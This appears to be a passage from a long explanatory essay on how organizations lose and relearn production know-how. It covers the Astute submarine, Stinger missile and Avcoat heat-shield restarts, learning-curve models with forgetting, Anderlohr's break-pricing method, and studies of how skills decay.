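Workers at Barrow had traditionally used drawings with little detail and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. For the Astute, designers used three-dimensional software whose drawings also specified the steps of the work. The yard had lost many of its experienced workers. The new drawings caused confusion and delay at first, because the remaining workers had to learn to follow them and the designers had to adapt them to the workforce.

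By August 2002 the program was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. In 2003 the ministry arranged for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, through the US government. About 100 of its designers and managers joined, of whom roughly a dozen moved to Barrow and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped produce the detailed drawings, and showed the yard how to fit out hull sections while they stood on end. One of them eventually became director of the project at Barrow.

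Electric Boat could help because it had kept working on submarines. The United States had gone ahead with its Seawolf class after the Cold War, while Britain dropped an ambitious new design and started again with a cheaper one. American officials had also worried early about a break in production. In January 1993 the Pentagon asked RAND to compare closing submarine production and restarting it later with continuing at a low rate. *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994) came out of that work. Like the physicists who had to visit a working TEA laser, Barrow learned from an organization that was still doing the work. But it also learned methods it had never used, so the American help did more than restore what Britain had lost.

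According to RAND, the National Audit Office, which examines government spending in Britain, estimated in 2009 that the contract would cost £1.35 billion (53 percent) more than planned and that the first boat was 57 months late. The Royal Navy commissioned that boat, HMS Astute, in August 2010.

Part of the overrun came from an unrealistically low original price rather than from the gap. A price set too low leads to an overrun even if the work goes well. The ministry pressed GEC Marconi, the winning bidder, to cut its price until it fell below the ministry's own estimate. During the negotiations, the allowance for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million, about 5 percent of the contract, when 10 to 15 percent would have been normal.

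The contract also paid the yard for milestones such as the volume of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out. The ministry had assumed that the new design software would save labor, but it raised costs. Electric Boat had needed to modify such software extensively before it was useful for submarines, which suggests that Barrow would have had this problem even without a gap.

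Other troubles did involve missing knowledge, but a reorganization had caused them, and Britain still had some of the knowledge that the Astute program lacked. The ministry made GEC Marconi responsible for the design, though the company had never designed a submarine. The ministry also cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off". GEC Marconi bought the Barrow yard but kept its design team at Farnborough, near London, and tension between the two managements kept Barrow's experienced designers out of that team. A different company employed people who refueled and repaired Britain's nuclear submarines at the Devonport dockyard in Plymouth. RAND thinks that they could have prevented some of the problems in testing if the program had involved them.

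RAND calls the gap "a big contributor" but does not estimate how big. It faults the ministry for not expecting the gap's effects or including the cost of rebuilding skills in its estimates, though it does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. That criticism seems fair, and it matches what went wrong with the Fogbank schedule. If the ministry had allowed for relearning, it would still have paid for it, but it could have chosen a realistic date and kept more of its own experts.

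### The Stinger missile

The Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent its stocks there and needed to replace them. Wes Kremer, the head of Raytheon, said the missile had been out of production for 20 years, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023). The company had called in retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff to build it from Carter-era blueprints. It was also taking test equipment out of warehouses and "blowing the spider webs off".

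Kremer's 20 years describes the gap in the Pentagon's orders better than the gap in production. Defense Daily called the $624.6 million contract of May 2022 the first production order for the Stinger since 2005. But Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* (2022) reported that the line was already in limited production that April for a foreign customer. An agency report on SpaceWar adds that Raytheon had stopped making the missile before that customer's $340 million order of 2021, and was still restarting the line. Production of the rocket motors had hardly stopped. Their maker says in L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger propulsion contract* (2024) that it had been producing them for decades for foreign sales and for an Army program that extends the life of old missiles.

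So final assembly did stop, for an uncertain length of time, while other parts of the supply chain kept going. This may be why the recovery was fairly simple. Raytheon still existed, knew which former employees to call, and could reach them, though many would have been dead if the war had begun fifteen years later.

Obsolete electronics were a bigger problem than lost skills. Greg Hayes, then chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, told investors in April 2022 that some components were no longer for sale and that engineers would have to redesign electronics in the seeker, which finds the target. Retirees could not help because their experience was with parts that nobody made any more. The foreign customer was supplying many of the obsolete components for its own missiles, and the remaining stock was small.

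The missile's age also meant that skilled workers still had to fit the nose cone by hand, as they had four decades earlier. To automate the work, Kremer said, Raytheon would have to redesign the whole seeker and put the new version through a lengthy certification. Raytheon's other employees had trained on more modern missiles, so the company couldn't simply move them to this one. Raytheon had to keep its old methods for much the same reason that NNSA had to keep the old Fogbank. Proving that a new version works can cost more than relearning how to make the old one.

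Kremer expected the restart to take about 30 months, mostly for setting up the factory and training people. No audit separates the cost of the restart from the price of the missiles. The 2022 contract also paid for engineering support, test equipment and the replacement of obsolete parts. Defense One reports that it covered 1,700 missiles, while GovConWire reports 1,300. Work under the contract was due to end in June 2026.

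Production has clearly resumed. Selinger reports in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says* that the Army planned to raise output by half, to 60 missiles a month, by 2025, which implies that Raytheon was already making about 40. In July 2026, Raytheon's parent, RTX, announced that it would double production with European partners and assemble the additional missiles in the Netherlands (RTX, 2026). The German company Diehl Defence, which previously made parts of the Stinger, will build the guidance section. This suggests that Raytheon has relearned the work, since it would be unlikely to pass it on to factories in two other countries otherwise. RTX did not say how many of the missiles ordered in 2022 it had delivered, so it is unclear whether the line met its original schedule.

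### The Avcoat heat shield

Avcoat protected the Apollo capsules from heat when they returned to Earth. As it heats up, its surface chars and slowly wears away, which carries heat off. The last Apollo capsule flew in 1975. In 2009 NASA chose Avcoat for Orion, the capsule of its new Moon program, so engineers had to revive a material that had been out of regular production for decades.

Engineers revived Avcoat, the material in Apollo's heat shield, and used it on Orion's first test flight in 2014. As on Apollo, the shield was a honeycomb whose cells workers filled one at a time. This took a lot of labor, so for Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, the builders attached Avcoat to the capsule in large blocks. The capsule landed safely, but charred material had broken away from the shield in many places where engineers had expected it to wear down evenly.

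In December 2024, NASA announced that the char had cracked because gas from the heated Avcoat could not escape in parts of the shield and built up pressure. Places where the Avcoat was naturally more permeable did not crack. The flight path contributed, because Orion dipped into the atmosphere and rose again before its final descent. Between the dips, the surface was too cool to form the porous char that lets gas out, but the material underneath was still hot enough to produce gas. NASA's ground tests used higher heating rates, at which porous char did form, so they did not reveal the problem.

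Permeability was therefore an unrecognized condition, like the impurity in Fogbank. But probably no one had lost this knowledge. The Apollo shields were built differently, and Apollo capsules returned by a different path. An Apollo veteran might have known how to fill a honeycomb but not how a block would behave between two dips into the atmosphere. The changes in design and flight path explain the damage better than forgetting does.

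A team that had made Avcoat continuously since Apollo might still have had a feel for how gas moves through it, and might have asked for a test at lower heating. The old honeycomb may also have limited the cracking without its builders having to think about it. If so, the engineers lost some protection when they removed the honeycomb, whether or not anyone had ever known about that protection.

NASA postponed Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, from September 2025 to April 2026 while it settled the heat shield question and worked on the capsule's life-support system. It kept the shield already installed and changed the return path to avoid the conditions that had caused the cracking. The four astronauts returned safely that month, which is good evidence that NASA understood the problem well enough to avoid it. The flight doesn't show whether the old honeycomb construction would have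 performed better, because NASA changed the path and didn't fly a honeycomb shield for comparison.

### The four restarts compared

| Restart | Gap | What was missing | How it was recovered | Cost and delay | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium pits | 18 years to the first new pits for the stockpile, then a second break of over 10 years | A plant, practiced production staff, and laboratory space approved for plutonium | Los Alamos developed a casting process and is adding equipment; NNSA plans a second plant | No complete cost estimate; second plant over $22 billion and due in 2035 | Cancelled plants, longer estimates of pit life, NNSA's record on construction |
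| Astute submarine | Almost 20 years between designs | Designers, suppliers, people who had tested a new class, and expert staff at the ministry | About 100 people from Electric Boat, and closer oversight by the ministry | 53 percent over the contract price and 57 months late, as of 2009 | Unrealistic price, inexperienced contractor, new design software |
| Stinger missile | 17 years between US production orders; a shorter break on the line | Trained assemblers and electronic parts | Retired employees taught new staff; engineers redesigned circuit cards | About 30 months to restart; no separate cost | Components no longer on sale |
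| Avcoat heat shield | Over 30 years between the last Apollo flight and NASA's choice of Avcoat for Orion | An understanding of how gas escapes from the new blocks | Investigation, then a different return path | Part of a seven-month postponement; no separate cost | New construction, new flight path, ground tests that did not match the flight |

Who took over the work seems to matter more than how long production had stopped. Avcoat had the longest gap before its revival but only a modest delay. The Astute program ran nearly five years late, even though its yard had barely stopped building submarines. Raytheon restarted its own missile and could call on its own retirees, whereas pit production and the Astute design each went to an organization that had not done the job before.

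### How typical the four are

Like Fogbank, these cases are well known partly because they went badly or made a good story. When a company reopens a line and ships the product on time, auditors have no reason to investigate and journalists have little to report.

A RAND study for the Pentagon is the nearest thing to a corrective. After the Cold War, the US government expected to close many weapon production lines and wanted to know whether it could reopen them. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) uses data collected from manufacturers on eleven aircraft and missile programs. Seven had stopped and restarted production, including the C-5 transport, the U-2 spy plane and the Maverick missile. Restarts of the other four had only been planned or proposed.

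The restarted lines produced their first unit about a year sooner than the original programs had, counting from the go-ahead or the contract. Restarted lines for major aircraft took about three years on average to deliver a first unit, which is also the normal wait for the slowest components. By this standard, the Stinger's 30 months is not unusual. The first unit after a restart needed about half as much production labor as the first unit ever made, and 30 to 40 percent as much engineering and tooling labor. One-time work, such as setting up the tools again, took about a tenth of the original labor, but this figure is based on two programs, one of them only a proposal.

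These comparisons are all with the start of the original program, when workers were making something for the first time. Restarts look much worse when compared with the end of the old line. In RAND's data, production labor per unit typically fell by about 20 percent each time the total number of units doubled. At that rate, the 200th aircraft takes about 18 percent of the labor of the first (0.8^7.6, because going from 1 to 200 takes about 7.6 doublings). If the line then stops and the next aircraft takes 52 percent of the labor of the first, which was the average in the study, it needs almost three times the labor of the 200th.

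In 16 of 20 comparisons, the first unit after the restart took as much labor as the tenth unit of the original run, or an even earlier one. These lines had therefore lost most of the speed that workers had gained through practice, yet they recovered without disaster and made the product again. Labor also fell more slowly after the restart than it had the first time.

Birkler and colleagues also found that the length of the gap had little effect on the recurring labor cost of the new units, although it did affect cost once they included one-time work. At a 1992 workshop, the manufacturers agreed that any loss of learning on a production line happens in the first year or two of a gap. If so, a three-year pause may slow a crew nearly as much as a fifteen-year one. But this was the manufacturers' opinion, and it concerned labor hours at companies that kept building other aircraft.

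The study has its own selection problem, in the opposite direction. It includes only lines that somebody thought worth restarting, so it leaves out those that looked hopeless. Some of the lines were also not completely idle. Lockheed continued to make spare parts and do maintenance for the C-5 and the S-3, a naval aircraft, after production ended. Seven restarts are also too few to rule out occasional disasters. If one restart in five failed badly, a random sample of seven would still contain no bad failures about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21).

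The study states two limits that matter for these four cases. It had no information about restarts in which the original developer and producer were gone, and it covered only industries in which trained workers, or people who could readily be trained, were available to hire. It warns that a restart might be less practical than its data suggest if a whole industry has declined and a generation of skilled workers has scattered.

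The Stinger fits within both limits, since its maker survived and was still building other missiles, and its restart looks much like the ones in the study. The pits fall outside them, because Rocky Flats closed and no other American plant made pits. The Astute does too, because its first contractor was new to submarines and its yard had lost three-quarters of its workforce, and the study's data also didn't include ships. Avcoat is harder to place, because the builders changed the product so much that the flight tested a new design as well as a restart. The pattern is reasonable but rests on few cases. Restarts probably go well as a rule when the same company still does similar work, but there is very little evidence about what happens when it doesn't.

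Birkler and colleagues also asked the manufacturers what a company should save when it closes a line. The manufacturers agreed on 40 items and rated 26 essential, including drawings, test procedures, special tools and lists of suppliers. Only three of the essential items were expensive to store. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, spent about $10 million of its own money to keep special tools after the first version was cancelled, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion when the government revived the program. Few companies would do the same without payment, and some had preferred to make sure an old line could never reopen and compete with their next product.

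The manufacturers rated the list of key personnel, the lessons learned and the videos of people at work as optional. Their rating makes sense, though it is surprising after the TEA laser and Fogbank, because they expected to keep building aircraft with many of the same methods and could assume that any future crew would already know how to rivet a wing. Rocky Flats had no successor crew that already knew the work, and for a plant like that the optional items might have been the most valuable of all.

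## How fast production knowledge fades, measured from factory records

The manufacturers RAND consulted believed that production knowledge disappears in the first year or two after a line stops. Economists have tried to measure the rate by comparing a factory's monthly output with the labor used per unit and estimating how much past production still helps. One team found that knowledge faded rapidly in the building of American ships during the Second World War, but a later researcher who studied the same ships found that it may not have faded at all.

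### A learning curve with fading

The production lines in RAND's study followed a learning curve, with labor per unit falling by about 20 percent at each doubling of the number built. T. P. Wright had described this pattern for aircraft in 1936, according to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, an economist's study of one airliner. The formula is:

y = A·K^(−b)

Here y is the labor needed for the next unit, A is the labor the first unit took, K is the factory's stock of production experience, and b sets how steep the curve is. In the simplest version, K is the number of units made so far. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours and labor falls by 20 percent each time K doubles, the second takes 800 hours, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Engineers call this an 80 percent curve, and its b is 0.322 because 2^(−0.322) = 0.8.

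A count never goes down, so an aircraft built twenty years ago adds as much to K as one built last month. Benkard finds this hard to believe, since few of the people who built Boeing's 747s in the early 1970s were likely to be at the company in the 1990s. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let the stock of experience shrink:

K(next month) = λ·K + output

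λ (lambda) is the share of experience that survives each month. Suppose λ is 0.96 and a factory with 100 aircraft's worth of experience builds three this month. Next month it has 99 (0.96 × 100 + 3). A factory can therefore lose experience while it is still producing, if it produces more slowly than it used to. At a steady three aircraft a month, its experience, K, settles at 75, because the three new aircraft replace the 4 percent that fades. Labor per aircraft then stops falling, whereas on an ordinary learning curve it would keep falling.

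### How researchers estimate λ

The simplest way to estimate λ is by trial and error. A researcher picks a value, say 0.95, and uses the output records to calculate K for every month since the first unit. The researcher then finds the A and b that best fit the labor records, measures the remaining errors, and repeats the process with other values of λ. The best estimate is the value that leaves the smallest errors.

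This works only if output has gone up and down. In a factory with steady output, K rises smoothly whatever λ is, and a slightly steeper learning curve can hide the fading. In Benkard's example, a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting fits the data as well as a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. Military aircraft programs usually have smooth schedules, which may be why decades of research on them found learning but no forgetting.

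But a factory that cuts production also lays people off. When orders return, it hires new people, pays overtime and runs short of parts, all of which raise labor per unit. The earlier months of low output have also reduced K in the formula, so the extra labor looks like the result of forgotten experience.

Product changes cause a similar error. If a shipyard starts building a different kind of ship, its workers need more hours for the unfamiliar parts, even if they remember everything about building the old kind. A researcher who counts both ships as the same product will conclude that the yard lost knowledge.

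Staff turnover is harder to classify. When a skilled riveter leaves, the organization loses knowledge even though nobody has forgotten anything, and the riveter may still be using the skill elsewhere. The difference matters to managers because higher pay might keep the riveter from leaving, but only practice maintains the skills of workers who stay. Records of output and labor hours can't separate the two losses. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* studied the question in a laboratory partly because outside influences easily distort field data.

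### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. The ships suit research on knowledge loss because many yards made nearly the same product at the same time. Argote and colleagues used data from several of the yards and found that knowledge gained through production faded quickly. They concluded that cumulative output, the usual measure of learning, significantly overstated how long learning lasts.

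Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a more detailed dataset from original records in the National Archives. This let him account for differences in what the yards were building, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine how forgetting related to labor turnover. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and he thought the true rate "may well be zero".

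Thompson's result deserves more weight because he had richer data on the same yards and could account for the product changes most easily mistaken for forgetting. But it does not show that shipbuilders never forget, because the yards were working at full capacity for a few years and the records include little of the long idle time when forgetting should be easiest to see.

Thompson had already questioned the learning half of the model in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). He found that large gains in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, were accompanied by more equipment per worker and a decline in the quality of the ships. If the added equipment caused part of the gains that economists had credited to experience, the true learning curve was flatter and a yard had less learning to lose.

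### The Lockheed L-1011

The L-1011 TriStar was a wide-body airliner that competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on the program. It gave Benkard its record of the direct labor that went into each aircraft. Output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year because the airline business was in turmoil, and this variation was useful for estimating λ.

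Labor hours for the first 112 L-1011s followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours then rose to a second peak around the 181st aircraft, finished in March 1980. A formula based only on the number of aircraft built could not explain this rise, because that number had kept growing.

Lockheed's labor per aircraft peaked when output had recovered from the slump. Idle workers kept on the payroll can't alone explain this, because labor per aircraft would then have peaked when output was lowest. Benkard argues that Lockheed lost experience during the slump and had to rebuild it with people who were new to their jobs. The union contract made this worse by requiring the company to fill each opening from inside if it could, then fill the post that person had left, and so on. One opening could move as many as ten people,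 most of whom then had to learn new work.

Benkard estimated λ at 0.952 when he treated all L-1011s as one product. The later L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage and a different cargo hold, so he also ran a version in which experience with one model counted only partly toward the other. The estimate of λ then rose to 0.960, which means that some of the apparent forgetting came from the change in product. He estimated that about 70 percent of the experience carried over between the models, and that the first -500 took about 25 percent more labor than one of the older models would have taken then.

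A λ of 0.96 leaves 61 percent of the firm's experience after a year (0.96^12). This loss is for Lockheed as a whole and includes the experience of workers who left or changed jobs, so it doesn't mean that each mechanic forgot two-fifths of the trade every year.

Benkard also had to allow for the fact that efficiency could affect output, not just output efficiency, because a more efficient firm can cut its prices and sell more aircraft. He therefore relied on changes in output that he could link to outside events, such as world economic growth and the price of oil, which affect how many aircraft airlines want but not how efficiently Lockheed builds them. Across all versions of his model, λ stayed between 0.946 and 0.960.

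A rival model without forgetting, in which building two kinds of L-1011 at once raises the cost of both, fit the data almost as well as the forgetting model. Benkard rejected it because it does not predict two increases in labor hours that forgetting does. Hours started to rise before the -500 arrived, and the -500 itself took more and more labor for about two years after its introduction, although the range of models had stopped changing.

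### The case against forgetting at Lockheed

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what tended to go wrong on such a production line. Clement (2011) describes their evidence in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

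Kleiner and colleagues first looked at strikes, when mechanics get out of practice while supervisors and managers take their places on the line and keep the organization's knowledge in use. At both companies, costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal. The researchers take this as a sign that individuals had forgotten a little and the organization hardly anything.

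But a strike is a weak test. By Benkard's own estimates, a complete three-month stop would raise labor per aircraft by only about 8 percent, which might well count as a slight rise. Strikers also come back, unlike many of the workers Lockheed laid off during the slump.

The second part of their case is stronger. Kleiner and colleagues built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance, whose owners may demand parts from aircraft still on the line. The model followed actual costs closely, including their rise when the company increased production to meet new orders. Benkard found the same pattern at Lockheed and attributed it to forgetting. When Kleiner and colleagues applied their model to the L-1011, forgetting again became less important.

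Benkard found that the 1977 strike at Lockheed explained little, but neither he nor Kleiner and colleagues had a direct record of parts shortages there. Kleiner and colleagues used a substitute measure, so nobody has shown how much of the rise in hours came from missing parts. Since shortages and inexperienced workers both appear when a factory speeds up again, a model that omits either will probably exaggerate the effect of the other. It seems safest to treat 0.96 as the fastest fading that the L-1011 data can support, and to expect that the true rate was slower.

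### Ambulance crews

Ambulance work is a useful comparison because the stakes are high and researchers can follow individual workers. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of declining skill among staff. They found organizational forgetting, caused partly by a sizable decline in skill.

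This is evidence that organizations forget for reasons other than staff turnover. It also suggests that a company can lose knowledge even if it keeps its staff, when they have too little to do. However, ambulance crews can't schedule emergencies and may see some kinds only rarely, so they may lose skill faster than a mechanic who fits the same door every week.

### What a one-year stop would cost

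When a line stops, output is zero, so K shrinks by the factor λ every month. After n months, K is λ^n times its old size, and labor per unit is λ^(−nb) times its old level. A and the original K cancel out, so the proportional change in labor per unit is the same for a small workshop and a large factory.

On an 80% learning curve, a factory that stops for twelve months with λ at 0.96 keeps 61 percent of its experience, and its next unit takes about 17 percent more labor than the last one before the stop (0.61^(−0.322) ≈ 1.17). With λ at 0.75, which represents the rapid fading that Argote and colleagues reported, the factory keeps about 3 percent of its experience, and the next unit takes about three times as much labor. If λ is 1, as Thompson says it may be, the next unit takes no more labor than the last.

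The figure of 17 percent combines Benkard's λ with a conventional learning curve. His own curve was much steeper, with b at about 0.63, because a factory whose experience keeps fading must learn quickly to improve at all. His two estimates together imply that the twelve-month stop raises labor by about 36 percent. Combining λ from one study with b from another can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of two, even if both studies are sound.

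Recovery in the model is slow. The factory that builds three aircraft a month and has settled at a K of 75 drops to a K of 46 after a year's stop. If the factory returns to three a month, it needs about 17 months to regain half of the lost K, and at that point its aircraft still take 7 percent more labor than before the stop.

### Why the formula fails over a generation

If production stops for twenty years, with λ at 0.96 and the 80% curve, the same calculation puts the labor for the next unit at about 23 times that for the last one before the stop. For the factory with a K of 75, that is nearly six times the labor its first aircraft took. The predicted labor passes that of the first aircraft after a stop of about nine years.

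This is hard to believe, because the people who built the first aircraft had to work out how to do it, while a later team has drawings, photographs, often some of the tools, and perhaps a finished aircraft to take apart. It also conflicts with RAND's finding that the first unit after a restart takes about half as much labor as the first ever made, not several times as much.

One reason is that the formula never levels off. It removes 4 percent of the remaining experience every month, until the factory has less than one aircraft's worth, an amount with no clear meaning. Parts of real production knowledge fade at different speeds. A mechanic's rhythm may go within weeks, but a drawing in a dry archive is just as useful after thirty years. The manufacturers' opinion that the loss happens early would make sense if skills like the mechanic's fade quickly and the records remain.

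A smooth curve that exaggerates the labor cost of a long gap can also hide the point at which recovery becomes much harder. Many employees joined together and will retire together, rather than leaving at a steady 4 percent a month for twenty years. While a few veterans are still alive, someone can telephone them, as Raytheon did for the Stinger, and the loss may look small. When the last of them dies, the organization loses whatever only they knew. The L-1011 records could not show such a sudden loss, because Lockheed was still building the aircraft throughout the 14 years they cover.

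### Anderlohr's method for pricing a break

Cost estimators have long used a method that does not need λ. George Anderlohr published it in 1969 in the article "What Production Breaks Cost". It divides a factory's learning into five elements and estimates how much of each a particular break will destroy. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, part of its cost-estimating guide, illustrates the method with a six-month break.

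| Element | What causes the loss | Weight | Share lost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Workers leave or move to other jobs | 30% | 51% | 15.3% |
| Supervision | Fewer supervisors, who may not know the job | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Continuity of production | The line moves or needs a new layout | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Tooling | Tools wear out, break or disappear | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
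| Methods | New tools require new instructions | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **30.9%** |

The estimator chooses the weights, which must add up to 100 percent, judges the losses, and then converts the total into labor hours. Hamilton (2012), in *Closed Form Solution for the Production Break Retrograde Method*, works through the example of a factory that has built 15 units on a 90% learning curve when a labor dispute stops it for six months. The first unit took 10,000 hours, and the 16th would have taken about 6,560 without the break. The factory had therefore learned to save about 3,440 hours per unit. Hamilton assumes that it loses 29 percent of this learning, or about 1,000 hours, so the 16th unit will take about 7,560.

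That is roughly what the sixth unit took on the original curve. Estimators therefore treat the factory as if it had gone back ten units and price the rest of the order from there. This last step is called the retrograde method.

The percentage applies to the hours saved, not to the cost of the next unit. GAO's short description can be misread on this point because it refers to adding a penalty of 30.9 percent. In Hamilton's example, losing 29 percent of the learning raises labor by only 15 percent, because the factory could never have learned to avoid much of the labor in the 16th unit.

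Unlike the depreciation formula, Anderlohr's method limits the loss, because a factory that loses everything goes back to its first unit. It also requires the estimator to consider what has happened to the particular production line, such as whether the supervisors are still there and whether anyone has moved the machines. The answers are judgments, though, so the loss Hamilton gives for a six-month break shows only what an estimator considered reasonable. It is equivalent to a λ of about 0.86, which is faster fading than Benkard measured.

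Continuity can matter a good deal. Benkard mentions that Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The first move, in the middle of production, was disastrous for the program. The second, between two production runs, did little harm, perhaps because there was less left to disrupt.

### Keeping a line warm or restarting it

Suppose Hamilton's factory has an order for twenty more units after the dispute. Without a break, it would build them as units 16 to 35 on its learning curve. After the break, it builds them as if they were units 6 to 25, which takes about 11,000 extra hours, or 9 percent more. A full-time worker puts in about 900 hours in six months, so the break costs as much as paying twelve people to wait. If keeping the line ready means paying more than twelve idle workers, it is cheaper to let them go and relearn.

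The case for keeping an idle crew is even weaker for longer breaks. If the factory lost all its learning and started again from unit 1, the twenty units would take about 23,000 extra hours, which is the most that relearning could add. Twelve idle people use up that many hours in about 13 months, and the total keeps growing every month after that. By this reckoning, almost no one should keep an idle crew for ten years, at Y-12 or anywhere else.

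The better way to keep a production line ready is to keep producing slowly, so that workers stay in practice and the customer gets something for the money. But slow production raises the labor needed for each unit. In the depreciation model with λ at 0.96, a factory that cuts its output to a quarter will eventually have a quarter of its former experience, and on an 80% curve each unit will take 56% more labor. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built a single model of the L-1011 at 40 a year instead of 20, the average aircraft would have taken 325,000 hours instead of 374,000. A government that stretches out an order to avoid a gap gives up such savings, which may be reasonable if it expects to need the line again.

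In GAO's example, people, supervisors and continuity account for 29 of the 31 percentage points lost, and tools and written methods account for less than two. A company that stored its tools and files but dismissed its workforce would therefore suffer nearly all of this loss. But the low figures for tools and methods assume that someone has looked after them for six months, and 5 percent would be far too low after twenty years of neglect.

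These sums also leave out most of what made the restarts in the previous section expensive, such as new buildings, obsolete parts and months of delay. An estimator can add those separately, but will find it much harder to put a price on the chance that the restarted line will make something that doesn't work.

### What labor hours leave out

Every estimate of λ from the ships and aircraft uses data from units that the factory finished and delivered. The records can show that an L-1011 took more hours to build than the one before, but both aircraft were completed. Anderlohr's method also assumes that the next unit will be completed, and predicts how many hours it will take.

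A factory's labor hours can fall while the quality of its work gets worse, and a learning curve based only on hours would show this as progress. Thompson measured the quality of Calship's vessels by their chance of developing serious fractures, which endangered their crews. As the yard needed fewer hours per ship, the ships became more likely to fracture.

Some research does measure forgetting by quality. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analyzes 2,732 attempts to improve quality at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer, and finds that forgetting eroded the gains. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the gains from learning by doing, according to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*. Lost quality is closer to the problem of a failed restart, but these suppliers were still making parts, and could notice a decline and correct it.

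The industry matters as well. Benkard notes that in aircraft and shipbuilding, most learning comes from workers repeating their tasks, whereas in chemical processing it comes from engineers who keep adjusting the process. When he wrote, researchers had found forgetting only in ships, aircraft and service franchises, all labor-intensive industries with high turnover. The rate at which riveters forget is a poor guide to how fast a plant loses the ability to make a material like Fogbank, whose quality depended on an impurity and hardly at all on how fast anyone worked. The bad batches of 2007 may have taken no more hours than good ones would have, in which case the problem would not have shown up in labor records.

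## Experiments on skill decay and on passing techniques down a chain of people

Psychologists can separate what people forget from the knowledge lost when workers leave, which factory records can't do. They train people, keep them from practicing for a while, and test the same people again. Other researchers study how knowledge is handed over by passing a task from person to person, so that each learner has only what the previous one left behind.

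### How fast people lose unused skills

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined the results of about 50 articles in a meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. After removing 11 extreme results, they had 178, covering 8,719 participants. To compare different tasks, they expressed each loss in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. After a drop of one standard deviation, the average person does only as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom out of 100 right after training.

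People tested within a day had lost almost nothing. For gaps of more than a year, Arthur and colleagues put the loss at 1.4 standard deviations in their summary and about 1.3 in their detailed results. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person does worse than about 92 percent of people did right after training. Arthur and colleagues misread this statistic as a percentage of earlier performance and write that the average participant performed at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound minor.

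Between these extremes, the loss did not rise steadily with time. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) thought the mix of tasks might be partly responsible, since several of the older studies had people memorize nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated the analysis using only studies of procedural skills from the same period. Procedural skills are learned actions that involve movement. The table compares the two sets of results, using Tatel's figures for accuracy.

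| Time without practice | Loss in standard deviations, all skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Number of results | Loss in standard deviations, procedural skills (Tatel) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (from 1 day) | 89 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 | 0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 | 0.18 | 2 |
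| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 | 1.12 | 6 |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 | 3 | 2.51 | 7 |

People kept procedural skills well for a week but had lost a great deal after a year. Most of the results in both columns come from short gaps, and only a handful cover gaps of more than a year.

Tatel then added the research published since 1998. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) appears to be a published version of this work and draws on the same number of reports, 457. According to the article, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. At these rates, people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

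These rates can't be extended to gaps of ten or twenty years. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main dataset were longer than a year, and Tatel excluded the two longest, of five and ten years, from the calculation. The estimate also assumes a straight-line decline, so it implies that after two years a trained person would be less accurate than someone who was never trained. The depreciation formula for factories goes wrong over long gaps in a similar way.

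The factory evidence consists mostly of labor hours, which measure speed rather than accuracy. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.00 standard deviations on tasks scored for accuracy and only 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. A worker who returns after a year may therefore have kept most of their speed but lost more of their accuracy, and labor hours would show only the loss of speed. The comparison is rough, because the studies scored for speed used different tasks from those scored for accuracy, and people can work faster by being less careful.

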